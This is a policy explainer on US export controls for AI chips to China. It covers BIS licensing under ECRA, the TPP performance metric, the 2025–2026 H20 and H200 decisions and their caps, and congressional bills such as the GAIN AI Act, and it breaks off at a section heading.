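# Bills in the US Congress to oversee where AI chips are used and to halt their export to China

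## How the United States controls exports of AI chips

An AI chip is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), that companies install by the thousand in data centers to train and run artificial intelligence models. American companies, chiefly Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD, design the most powerful ones, and since October 2022 the US government has required a license to send them to China. The executive branch wrote that requirement and can loosen or tighten it without Congress. In 2025 it barred sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then allowed them, then announced that it would also allow sales of the much more powerful H200. Members of Congress from both parties responded with bills that would stop such sales, give Congress a say in them, or require checks on where exported chips end up. Most of these bills build on a licensing system with origins in the 1940s.

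### What the chips do and who makes them

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers. In training, computers repeatedly run text or images through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust the numbers slightly. In inference, the numbers stay fixed and the model produces answers for users. Both consist mostly of multiplying numbers and adding the results, and a chip can do many of the multiplications at once because most do not depend on one another. GPUs began as hardware for drawing computer graphics, as *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) recounts, but they also suit this parallel work. Inference also needs fast memory, because the chip must keep fetching the model's numbers while it produces an answer.

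Very few companies can supply advanced AI chips. In *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026), the former State Department lawyer Joe Khawam explains that American firms lead in design, TSMC in Taiwan does most of the manufacturing, and US, Japanese and Dutch companies build the machines that chip plants use. China has its own chip designers, including Huawei. Their designs lag, but the larger problem, according to Khawam, is that Chinese plants cannot make advanced chips in the numbers that Chinese AI companies want. A rule that binds a handful of firms can therefore cut off most of the supply.

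US export law can apply to chips made in Taiwan. It covers foreign-made goods that contain more than a minimal share of American content, and the foreign direct product rule extends it to certain goods that foreign firms make with American technology, software or equipment.

### Who decides on a license

The Constitution gives Congress the power to "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations", so a president who blocks or permits an export is using authority delegated by Congress. Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021), in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, trace this delegation to 1940, when Congress let the president control exports of military equipment. A peacetime system followed in 1949. The later statutes had expiration dates, and Congress often let them lapse. From 1994 to 2018, presidents kept the controls in force almost continuously by declaring a national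 emergency.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) has no expiration date, so presidents no longer have to improvise when their authority to control exports lapses. Congress lost its regular occasion to revisit the terms, although the earlier lapses had never stopped a president from continuing the controls. If Congress dislikes how the executive uses ECRA, it now has to pass a new law, over a veto if necessary.

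ECRA covers exports, reexports (sending an item on from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers these controls. It keeps a list of controlled items, with a separate entry for AI chips. Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. China belongs to a group of countries under a US arms embargo. BIS confirmed in 2026 that exporters need a license to ship advanced chips anywhere outside the United States if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these countries, which includes Chinese companies operating abroad, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client note *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

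The bureau's regulation on *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* sets out how applications are reviewed. BIS must act on an application or refer it to other departments within nine days of registering it. Defense, State and Energy may review any application, and have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that does not respond is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee, whom the Secretary of Commerce picks, makes the decision. A dissenting department can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a board of cabinet secretaries, and then to the president. The regulation sets a 90-day limit for the process, but the time BIS spends checking the buyer or negotiating conditions with the applicant does not count toward it, and the president has no deadline.

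Congress has little role in licensing exports. The executive branch must notify congressional committees 30 days before licensing certain sensitive goods to countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism. The regulation names Iran, North Korea and Syria, and China is not on the list. A 2025 law requires BIS to report to Congress each year on its licensing, but these reports come after the chips have shipped.

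BIS sets a review policy for each class of goods, which determines how officials treat a license application. Under a "presumption of denial," they refuse the application unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Under "case-by-case review," they weigh the particular sale with no presumption either way, and may still deny the license. BIS clarified in October 2023 that it can approve a sale under a presumption of denial, although some lawyers describe that policy as "effectively barring" exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

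Still, BIS can quickly open or close a market by moving a chip from one policy to the other. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) shifted the H200 to case-by-case review for China and took effect the day it was published, January 15, 2026. ECRA exempts such rules from the usual public notice, comment period and delay before taking effect. BIS can undo the change just as fast, which is a large part of why some members of Congress want the limits in a statute.

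### Measuring a chip

To decide which chips need a license, BIS uses a score called total processing performance (TPP). The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second. The formula doubles it because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed on the datasheet. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied. Many chips run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length stops a manufacturer from changing the score merely by quoting a different precision. If a chip has several processing units, BIS adds up their scores, and if different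 precisions give different results, BIS uses the highest.

NVIDIA lists the H200's speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, but that figure relies on a shortcut that skips zeros in the data. BIS counts only the speed without the shortcut, which is half as much, or 989.5 trillion. Multiplying that by 16 gives a TPP of 15,832. The 8-bit figures give the same TPP (3,958 halved is 1,979, times 8 is 15,832). This is more than three times the main control threshold of 4,800.

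BIS also considers performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimeters. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls under the strictest tier if its density reaches 5.92, so a designer cannot avoid that tier simply by making a small, fast chip. A lower tier covers less dense chips, in most cases once their TPP reaches 2,400. The news explainer *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* gives the H20's TPP as 2,368.

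TPP measures a chip's arithmetic performance but not its memory. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, points out that the H200 has the same logic die as the older H100. The H200 differs only in having more and faster memory, and Nvidia advertises it as up to twice as fast as the H100 at running large language models. The H20 has a low TPP but good memory. A limit on TPP alone therefore restricts training more than inference, and BIS's 2026 rule adds a separate limit on memory bandwidth.

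### From the first chip controls to the H20 reversal

Until 2022 the government mostly controlled chip exports by restricting sales to particular buyers. During the first Trump administration BIS put Huawei and other Chinese firms on its Entity List, a register of companies that need a license for American goods. A listed firm can evade the restrictions by restructuring or by buying through a company that is not listed. In October 2022 BIS began restricting the chips themselves, requiring a license to sell China any chip above certain performance levels, including Nvidia's A100 and H100.

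Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with the speed of the links between chips cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its AI model. A year later BIS redefined the thresholds using TPP and performance density, which restricted both chips, and Nvidia released the H20. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes this as calibrating products to fall just below the thresholds. Nvidia followed the rules, but each round gave Chinese buyers about a year of access to chips that BIS later restricted.

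In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing to most of the world. The rule exempted 18 partner countries, capped how much computing power most others could import, and kept a presumption of denial for license applications covering China, Russia and North Korea. It aimed to keep Chinese firms from getting or using chips through third countries. In May 2025, BIS under Trump announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. As of June 2026 no replacement had appeared, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Congress's auditors had also found that the announcement was itself a rule, which could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. Some accounts describe the Diffusion Rule as rescinded, but it had not been formally rescinded.

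On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it now needed a license to sell the H20 chip to China, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments (NVIDIA, 2025). In July the administration began to grant licenses, and in August it announced that the government would take 15% of the proceeds. The legal basis for that share was doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and ECRA forbids fees for considering a license. At the end of August, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the government had published no regulation to put the share into effect, and the company had shipped nothing under the new licenses (Fortune, 2025). Meanwhile, Beijing was telling Chinese companies not to buy the H20, citing security. Khawam thinks it more likely wanted to protect domestic chipmakers and hold out for something better.

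Congress did not change the licensing powers in ECRA between April and August. The administration used the same statute to impose a ban and then lift it, and used it again in December for its decision on the H200.

### How a chip bill becomes law

A bill goes first to the committees that handle its subject, which for export controls are House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking. A committee can amend the bill and vote to send it on, but usually ignores it. If a committee approves the bill, the Congressional Budget Office estimates its cost. The cost is rarely an obstacle for chip bills. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), for example, the office expected BIS to need about ten more employees and $12 million over six years.

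The full House and Senate then vote on the bill. A simple majority is enough to pass it in the House, but the Senate generally needs 60 of its 100 votes to end debate on a contested bill. Both chambers must approve identical text, but they often pass different versions, or only one of them acts. The president then signs or vetoes the bill. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which is hard to get for a bill meant to restrain the sitting president.

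The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill, is therefore an appealing vehicle for export controls. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, and a president can block a provision only by vetoing the whole bill. Trump vetoed the bill for fiscal 2021 for reasons unrelated to export controls, and Congress overrode him. Congress has used the NDAA for export controls before. ECRA became law as part of the NDAA for fiscal 2019. Khawam notes that Congress also used the NDAA for fiscal 1999 to move commercial satellites from Commerce Department licensing to the stricter State Department system, out of concern about technology reaching China.

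The route is risky for sponsors because a small group of senior members settles the final text, largely in private, and can drop a provision without anyone publicly voting against it. In 2025 the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American chip buyers ahead of Chinese ones, passed the Senate but was dropped from the final defense bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it.

### Four things a bill can restrict

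The bills differ in what they try to stop. Some restrict open, licensed sales of chips to buyers in China. Congress can do this fairly directly, by ordering the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to deny export licenses or by making it wait while Congress reviews them.

Diversion means moving a legally exported chip to a place or user its license does not allow, for instance from a data center in Southeast Asia to one in China. ECRA, which covers reexports and transfers, already prohibits this. Diversion is hard to detect, so bills that address it would add duties to check and report where chips are.

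Remote access lets a Chinese company use AI chips that stay in another country. The company rents computing power from a data center there and trains its model over the network. If the data center's owner is not Chinese, a ban on chip sales to China does not apply, because no one has sold a chip to a Chinese buyer. The Diffusion Rule would have narrowed this gap.

The US government has restricted China's capacity to make its own chips through controls on chipmaking machines, design software and high-speed memory, and later on components for the machines, as CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes. The case for limiting chip sales to China depends heavily on these controls. If Chinese plants could make enough good chips for the country's AI companies, refusing to sell those companies Nvidia's chips would cost Nvidia revenue and slow China very little.

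## The decision to sell H200 chips to China, and the case for and against it

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue, as the law firm Covington recounts in *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Until then the administration had allowed nothing stronger than the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's TPP. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had spent months lobbying for the change. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

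### What the January 2026 rule requires

The next month, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule covering chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fall under both limits. They qualify for case-by-case review only if they go from the United States to a user in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data center in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial.

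The exporter must certify that the chips are not for military or intelligence users, weapons programs or companies on the Entity List, and that none of these will use them remotely. It must also tell BIS how the buyer screens its own customers and guards the chips. If the buyer rents out computing power, BIS also gets a list of intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places. Such a buyer needs BIS's agreement to give the weights of a model trained on the chips (the numbers that make up the model) to anyone not named in the license.

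To protect American buyers, the exporter must also certify that sales to China will not delay any US order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for US users.

Before each shipment leaves, an independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips on US soil to confirm their performance. This requirement also allows the government to collect its 25%. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for the test, and the day after BIS released the rule, Trump proclaimed a 25% tariff on importing them. The charge is therefore formally a tax on imports, not a forbidden tax on exports. In *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, doubts that the arrangement would survive in court, but thinks Nvidia and AMD are unlikely to sue because they benefit from it.

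### How many chips the cap allows

The rule limits exports of a chip model to China to 50% of the amount shipped to American customers for use in the United States since the model first went on sale, measured by total processing performance (TPP). Because all past sales count, the limit was already high in January 2026, even though most American buyers had by then moved on to newer chips.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated the limit in *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026). It started from an estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and judged that two million of these were H200s. It then assumed that American customers had bought 85%:

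2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000 H200s

AMD's MI325X adds the computing power of about 40,000 more H200s, for a total of roughly 890,000 "H200-equivalents." The 85% is the least certain figure, because CNAS took it from the US share of AI supercomputers outside China, and H200 buyers may be distributed differently. CNAS expected the limit to stay roughly the same, while IAPS expected it to rise at first by about 150,000 chips a quarter as American purchases continued. CNAS calculates that China could import 2.3 million H200-equivalents if BIS also licensed the older and weaker chips that the rule covers.

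Commentators often describe the cap as about twice China's own yearly output. CNAS based this comparison on two forecasts for 2026. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected China to make 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, limited by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Bloomberg had reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 of the 910C and 100,000 of a stronger chip. CNAS converted both forecasts to H200-equivalents using TPP and got an average of 390,000.

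That average implies that a 910C is worth about three-quarters of an H200. The SemiAnalysis forecast is then about 230,000 H200-equivalents and the Bloomberg forecast about 550,000, so the cap could be 1.6 to 3.9 times a year's Chinese production. Even at the low end, licensed imports up to the cap would more than double the computing power China gained in 2026. The gain for inference would be even larger, according to IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*.

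### Who got licenses, and what shipped

On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under ECRA to publish the licensing records. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000.

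According to Mathur, in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, BIS approved the sale of 75,000 H200s each to Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and 24,780 Nvidia chips to the ride-hailing company DiDi. It also approved AMD to sell about 75,000 chips each to DiDi and to subsidiaries of Tencent and ByteDance. AMD's approvals total about 225,000 chips, which is hard to reconcile with the cap. If the chips were MI325Xs, that is more than five times as many as CNAS thought AMD could sell to China. CNAS may have underestimated AMD's American sales, or BIS may have approved more chips than the cap allows AMD to ship.

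Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD all won approvals, and all four are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of Chinese military companies. The Pentagon added some buyers to that list only after BIS had cleared their licenses (Inquisitr, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026). BIS did not necessarily break its own rule by approving the others, because the rule excludes military users and companies on the Entity List but does not mention the Pentagon's list.

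As of May 11, 2026, no company had shipped any approved chips, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, about 2% of its revenue, as CBS News reported in *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. On November 17, five days after Huang resigned, interim chief executive Colette Kress told investors that the company had stopped these shipments, but gave no reason. The board reinstated Huang on November 23. Nvidia stopped the shipments on its own and could resume them without a change in the rule.

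### Beijing's limits on buying

China's government has probably kept more H200s out of the country than Washington has. In January 2026 Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents that the chips could not enter the country, and officials told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary," according to CNAS. By July officials were telling companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number to train models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. Beijing wanted the companies to use Chinese processors first for inference.

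By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report CNA published as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The Hong Kong number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. IAPS's revenue estimate for the 25% fee implies a price of about $30,000 per chip. At that price, 600,000 chips would cost $18 billion, while the $2.4 billion in Nvidia's accounts would buy 80,000. Nvidia may not have booked the stored chips as sales, or the sources may have overestimated the stock.

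Chinese companies want more computing power than they can get. By the end of October, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, worth more than $35 billion at list price.

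Beijing may have several motives for refusing the chips. Khawam reports that Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the refusal is "almost certainly a negotiating tactic." Khawam adds that Beijing dislikes paying a tariff to its main rival and fears depending on a supplier that Washington has already cut off more than once. Selling chips to keep China dependent is harder when its government can see the purpose and limit its purchases accordingly.

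### The case for selling

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, has argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips, because Washington then keeps some leverage and Huawei loses customers. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favors the technology industry, adds in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) that the sales pay for American research into the next generation of chips. It opposes the 25% fee, which reduces the money for that research.

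Much of China's dependence on Nvidia comes from software. Developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, while the Chinese equivalents are unstable and badly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Developers who can get Nvidia chips have little reason to switch. If enough developers have to switch, they will find and fix the faults in Huawei's software, and Huawei will have a better product to sell abroad.

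But four years of controls have not ended Chinese developers' dependence on Nvidia. As of September 2026, leading developers including DeepSeek still trained their models on Nvidia chips and used Chinese ones mostly for inference, according to Inc. Russia. Earlier sales of the H800 and H20 may have kept them dependent, as Sacks hopes H200 sales will. Still, it is unclear how Washington could use this leverage. Nobody can switch off an H200 remotely, and a company that has bought hundreds of thousands at once can ignore a threat to stop sales for quite some time.

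The money matters less, since 850,000 H200s at $30,000 each would bring in about $25 billion before the government's share, or three weeks of Nvidia's revenue at its autumn 2026 rate. Nvidia's research does not depend on these sales. The company has more at stake in the future market, which Morgan Stanley thinks could reach $96 billion for AI computing in China by 2030. That is still less than the $115.8 billion Nvidia took in during the quarter to October 2026.

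Advocates of selling have a better argument in the history of satellite export controls. After the State Department took over licensing of commercial satellites in 1998, foreign customers faced delays in buying any satellite with American parts. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space began building satellites without those parts, and Chinese rockets could launch them. American manufacturers lost market share, but the satellite business slumped around the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the loss came from the controls. In the defense bill for fiscal 2013, Congress let the president return licensing of most commercial satellites to the Commerce Department but kept the ban on exporting them to China.

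The satellite controls hurt American companies largely because they covered sales to allies, and because a European company could supply a comparable product. A halt on chip sales to China would not affect sales to allies, and nobody outside the United States can yet offer China good AI chips in large numbers. The precedent is therefore a stronger argument against worldwide licensing, such as the Diffusion Rule, than against a ban on sales to China. It would become more relevant to a China ban if Huawei could make and export large numbers of chips comparable to Nvidia's.

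### The case for stopping

China has plenty of engineers and electricity but lacks computing power. Rush Doshi, a former China official on the National Security Council, warned that American hardware could therefore be "possibly decisive in the AI race" (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Chinese researchers also describe this shortage. In January 2026, Alibaba's top AI scientist gave at most a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, mainly because of the lack of computing power, according to Khawam.

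Sales up to the cap would have given China nearly as much computing power as OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025. But CNAS concedes that the American lead will still grow if US computing power keeps tripling each year and sales to China stay fixed. In that case, the lead would only be smaller than without the sales. CNAS worries more that selling the H200 sets a precedent for selling Blackwell chips on the same terms.

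Selling H200s to China may also delay better chips for American buyers. Both the H200 and Nvidia's Blackwell B200 use a type of memory called HBM3e. The Institute for Progress calculates that if memory makers cannot produce any more of it, every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 B200s, which together would have 1.7 times the processing power of those H200s. That assumption is extreme, since high prices should lead to some extra supply. But SK Hynix, which makes most of the world's HBM, had already sold its entire 2026 output when the rule came out, and TSMC's chief executive described demand for its advanced production as about three times what it could make. An exporter would struggle to certify honestly that its sales to China did not delay other buyers' orders.

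The Chinese military can benefit from Nvidia's chips by hiring a company that has them, even if, as Nvidia has said, it has not bought any itself (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). CNAS cites research from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that found that nearly three-quarters of the organizations that won multiple AI contracts from China's armed forces were civilian companies that reported no state ownership. Chinese law also obliges companies to assist the military and the security services, so Alibaba may have no lawful way to refuse what the BIS rule requires it to refuse.

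BIS can check some of the rule's conditions. A laboratory can measure a chip's performance before it leaves the United States, and BIS can compare the number shipped with American sales. Once the chips are in a Chinese data center, BIS has to rely on what the buyer tells it. IAPS doubts that BIS could detect a forbidden user logging in remotely, or a company copying model weights across a Chinese network. Checking the chips' location would help catch chips sent to the wrong building, but not a military researcher using them from another city. McGuire, in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, calls the policy incoherent and unenforceable, and would ban all AI chip exports to China.

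This is the strongest part of the case against the rule, but it does not settle whether to sell. Someone who thinks the sales weaken Huawei could accept that some chips will serve the military and still consider them worthwhile. The argument then depends on whether the sales do weaken Huawei.

### Does an H200 replace a Huawei chip?

If Huawei can make more chips than it can sell, each H200 that reaches China takes an order away from it, as Sacks and Huang argue. But if Huawei already sells every chip it can make, each H200 adds to China's computing power without taking orders from Huawei for now.

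The evidence from 2026 mostly supports the second possibility. Huawei raised the price of its Ascend 950DT chip by 60%, citing a shortage of components, according to Inc. Russia. A company with unsold stock would be unlikely to do that. Epoch AI finds that HBM is what limits Huawei's production, and estimates that even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, the company will make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. With only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures the Ascend chips, also needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished processor, while TSMC needs about three for similar technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

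Huawei sounds much more confident in its announcements. One of its chairmen, Eric Xu, said in autumn 2026 that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews's *Глава Huawei* (2026). Another chairman, Wang Tao, said at the company's September conference that customers had installed more than 1,000 of its "super-nodes," large clusters of 910C chips that work as one machine. The next generation, the Ascend 960, would arrive in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*, which cites the Financial Times.

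Huawei has an interest in seeming strong, but these statements are compatible with Epoch AI's estimate even if they are true. Huawei could lead the Chinese market because its main competitor has almost stopped supplying it. Its share of sales is therefore weak evidence of whether China has enough chips, and the H200's tripled price suggests that China does not.

Huang repeated the protected-market argument to congressional investigators on December 1, 2026, according to The Business Times article *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. He said that without Nvidia in China, Huawei can grow and improve its chips at home, then set standards for the rest of the world. The current shortage does not refute this claim, because it is about later years. Extra revenue and guaranteed customers can pay for new factories, and Epoch AI expects Chinese memory production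 to narrow the gap by 2030.

The argument is flawed because Beijing protects Huawei's market whatever Washington decides. It steers inference toward Chinese chips and lets in only as many H200s as it chooses. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, argued in July that China was using limited imports to relieve its companies while it built a domestic replacement (FDD (2026)). Wei Shaojun, the vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, has publicly said much the same: "The purpose of importing is to catch up better."

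For about the next two years, a halt would probably deprive China of more computing power than Huawei could replace. Any boost it gave Chinese chipmaking would come later and would depend heavily on whether China can get memory and chipmaking machines. People who expect the most important advances in AI before 2029 therefore have good reason to favor a halt. What happens to Huawei in the 2030s should matter more to those who expect a contest lasting decades, but there is much less evidence about that period.

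### What would settle the question

The chips in Hong Kong could provide a good test of whether the sales displace Chinese chips or add to China's total supply. If the stock really is 600,000, it exceeds a year of Chinese production on either forecast CNAS used. If Beijing let them all in and Huawei had to cut its prices or delay new production, the sales would be displacing Chinese chips, but if Huawei still had a waiting list, they would be adding to the total.

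A long halt would test the opposite claim, that cutting China off speeds up its own industry. One sign of this would be Chinese companies training their leading models on Ascend chips. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, and whether it uses them for training will be relevant evidence. Another sign would be Chinese HBM output rising faster than manufacturers had planned before Nvidia stopped shipping. Such a rise would be hard to attribute to American policy, though, because Beijing has been pushing its companies toward domestic chips even in the months when Washington was willing to sell.

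## The GAIN AI Act and the SAFE Chips Act: American buyers first, and a 30-month freeze

In the months before Trump announced the H200 sales, senators from both parties proposed two bills to limit what Nvidia could sell to China. The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act would have let chipmakers sell to China only after meeting American demand. The Secure and Feasible Exports (SAFE) of Chips Act would have banned sales there of data-center chips more powerful than the H20. Neither became law, but parts of both reappeared in 2026.

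### What a seller would have to certify

Senators Jim Banks (R-Indiana) and Elizabeth Warren (D-Massachusetts) first proposed GAIN as an amendment to the Senate's defense bill on September 2, 2025, weeks after the administration reopened H20 sales. On November 6, they and four other senators introduced a more detailed version as a separate bill, the *GAIN AI Act of 2025*.

The November bill requires a license to sell an advanced data-center chip to any company that is located or headquartered in a "country of concern," or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. About two dozen countries qualify, including China, and the bill also names Hong Kong and Macau. It covers the chips that BIS already controlled by performance, and adds any chip with memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second. The memory limit extends the bill to the H20, whose TPP is just below the older thresholds.

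An applicant for a license has to certify four things:

- Americans had a right of first refusal. The seller must publish a notice, give Americans at least 15 business days to ask for the chips, and prefer any American who then takes "material steps" to complete the purchase within another 15 business days.
- The seller has no backlog of American orders for the chip, or for a comparable chip that relies on a substantially similar production process or supply.
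- The seller cannot reasonably foresee that the sale will cause a backlog, or reduce critical production capacity for American buyers, in the 12 months after export.
- The seller is not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms than Americans get.

BIS must deny any application that lacks the certification. Even if the seller certifies all four, BIS can refuse the license for other reasons.

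Suppose the bill had been law in late 2025 and a Chinese cloud company had ordered 10,000 H20s. Nvidia publishes a notice, which need not name the customer or the price. A start-up in Texas asks for 2,000 of the chips and signs a purchase order. A university asks for 500 but cannot find the money in time. Nvidia has to sell 2,000 chips to the start-up, which leaves 8,000 for the Chinese company.

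But Nvidia is also three months late on an American cloud company's order for its newer Blackwell chips. This blocks the H20 sale only if the two chips are "comparable," which the bill largely leaves to BIS to decide. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, argued that they have the same components and come from the same factories, according to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*. If BIS found the chips comparable, Nvidia could not certify that it had no backlog, and BIS would have to deny the license for all 8,000 H20s, even though no American wanted them. The cloud company would benefit only if Nvidia used the spare capacity to make more Blackwells.

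The backlog test has a large gap because an order counts as backlogged only if the seller cannot fill it within "commercially standard" lead times. If every customer waits a year for a new chip, a year may become the standard. The production capacity test has no such exception and would probably stop more sales, since each chip made for China when factories are full could take the place of one for an American buyer. BIS could use the seller's statements to its own investors to apply this test.

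### Were American buyers short of chips?

The September amendment, printed in the Congressional Record, stated that demand for advanced AI chips "far exceeds the supply." Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group that campaigned for the bill, gave senators some evidence in a letter that month. In late 2024, customers had booked Nvidia's Blackwell chips about 12 months ahead. Some analysts expected advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, to remain a bottleneck through 2028. In August 2025, Jensen Huang told investors that the H100 and H200 were "sold out."

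Nvidia replied on X that people had misunderstood. It said that its cloud partners could rent out every H100 and H200 they had online, but that Nvidia itself had "more than enough" of both to fill every new order without delay, according to TipRanks' copy of the statement. The company also denied that selling H20s reduced its supply of other products.

The distinction is reasonable, since cloud companies can run out of chips to rent while the manufacturer still has some to sell. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, suggested that waits of several months may be normal for advanced GPUs. But Nvidia gave no figures for its stock or delivery times in its statement, and it promised prompt delivery only of the H100 and H200, while the letter's evidence of a year-long wait was about Blackwell.

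Nvidia was probably right about the H20s it had already made and could not sell after the April ban, because selling them took nothing from American buyers. But new H20s would need memory and packaging that other chips also use. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) argued that since 2022 customers have wanted more Nvidia chips than TSMC could make, so any chips for China would have left fewer for other customers.

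Some of the best evidence against a chip shortage came from the buyers. In October 2025 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company had been short of space or power in recent years, not really of processors. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also thought power might be the bottleneck, but said chips could become one later. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) cites both remarks to argue that Congress was working on the wrong problem.

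Yet Microsoft and Amazon supported GAIN. They may have expected chips to become scarce again, but the November bill also benefited large cloud companies by letting a "trusted United States person" send chips to its own data centers in most countries without the licenses it would otherwise need. To qualify, a company would have to keep most of its computing power in the United States, pass annual audits or attest that it complied, and be no more than 10% owned by entities based in countries of concern.

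The shortages of memory and factory capacity in early 2026 support the sponsors' view of where the market was heading, but they do not show that H20 sales in September 2025 were making Americans wait for chips.

Americans for Responsible Innovation also argued that if Nvidia did have enough chips, it could supply American buyers and then export the rest, so the bill would do it little harm. This is mostly right, but the seller would still have to wait at least 15 business days and sign a 12-month forecast that officials might judge in hindsight, as Brookings pointed out. Brookings also expected the public notices to push down prices, because foreign buyers would know that an American could take the chips at the last moment. The Senate bill reduces that problem by letting sellers keep prices, customers and delivery dates confidential. The House version of the *GAIN AI Act of 2025*, by Republican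 John Moolenaar and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, has no such protection.

The bill would probably have helped small businesses and start-ups less than Warren suggested when she said it would keep them from waiting behind China's technology giants. According to the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, most advanced chips go to a few large cloud companies, which rent computing power to start-ups and universities. The bill would have forbidden officials to choose between American buyers, so Nvidia could have sold everything to its largest customers. Start-ups would then have benefited only if there was more computing power to rent or it became cheaper.

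### Passage in October, removal in December

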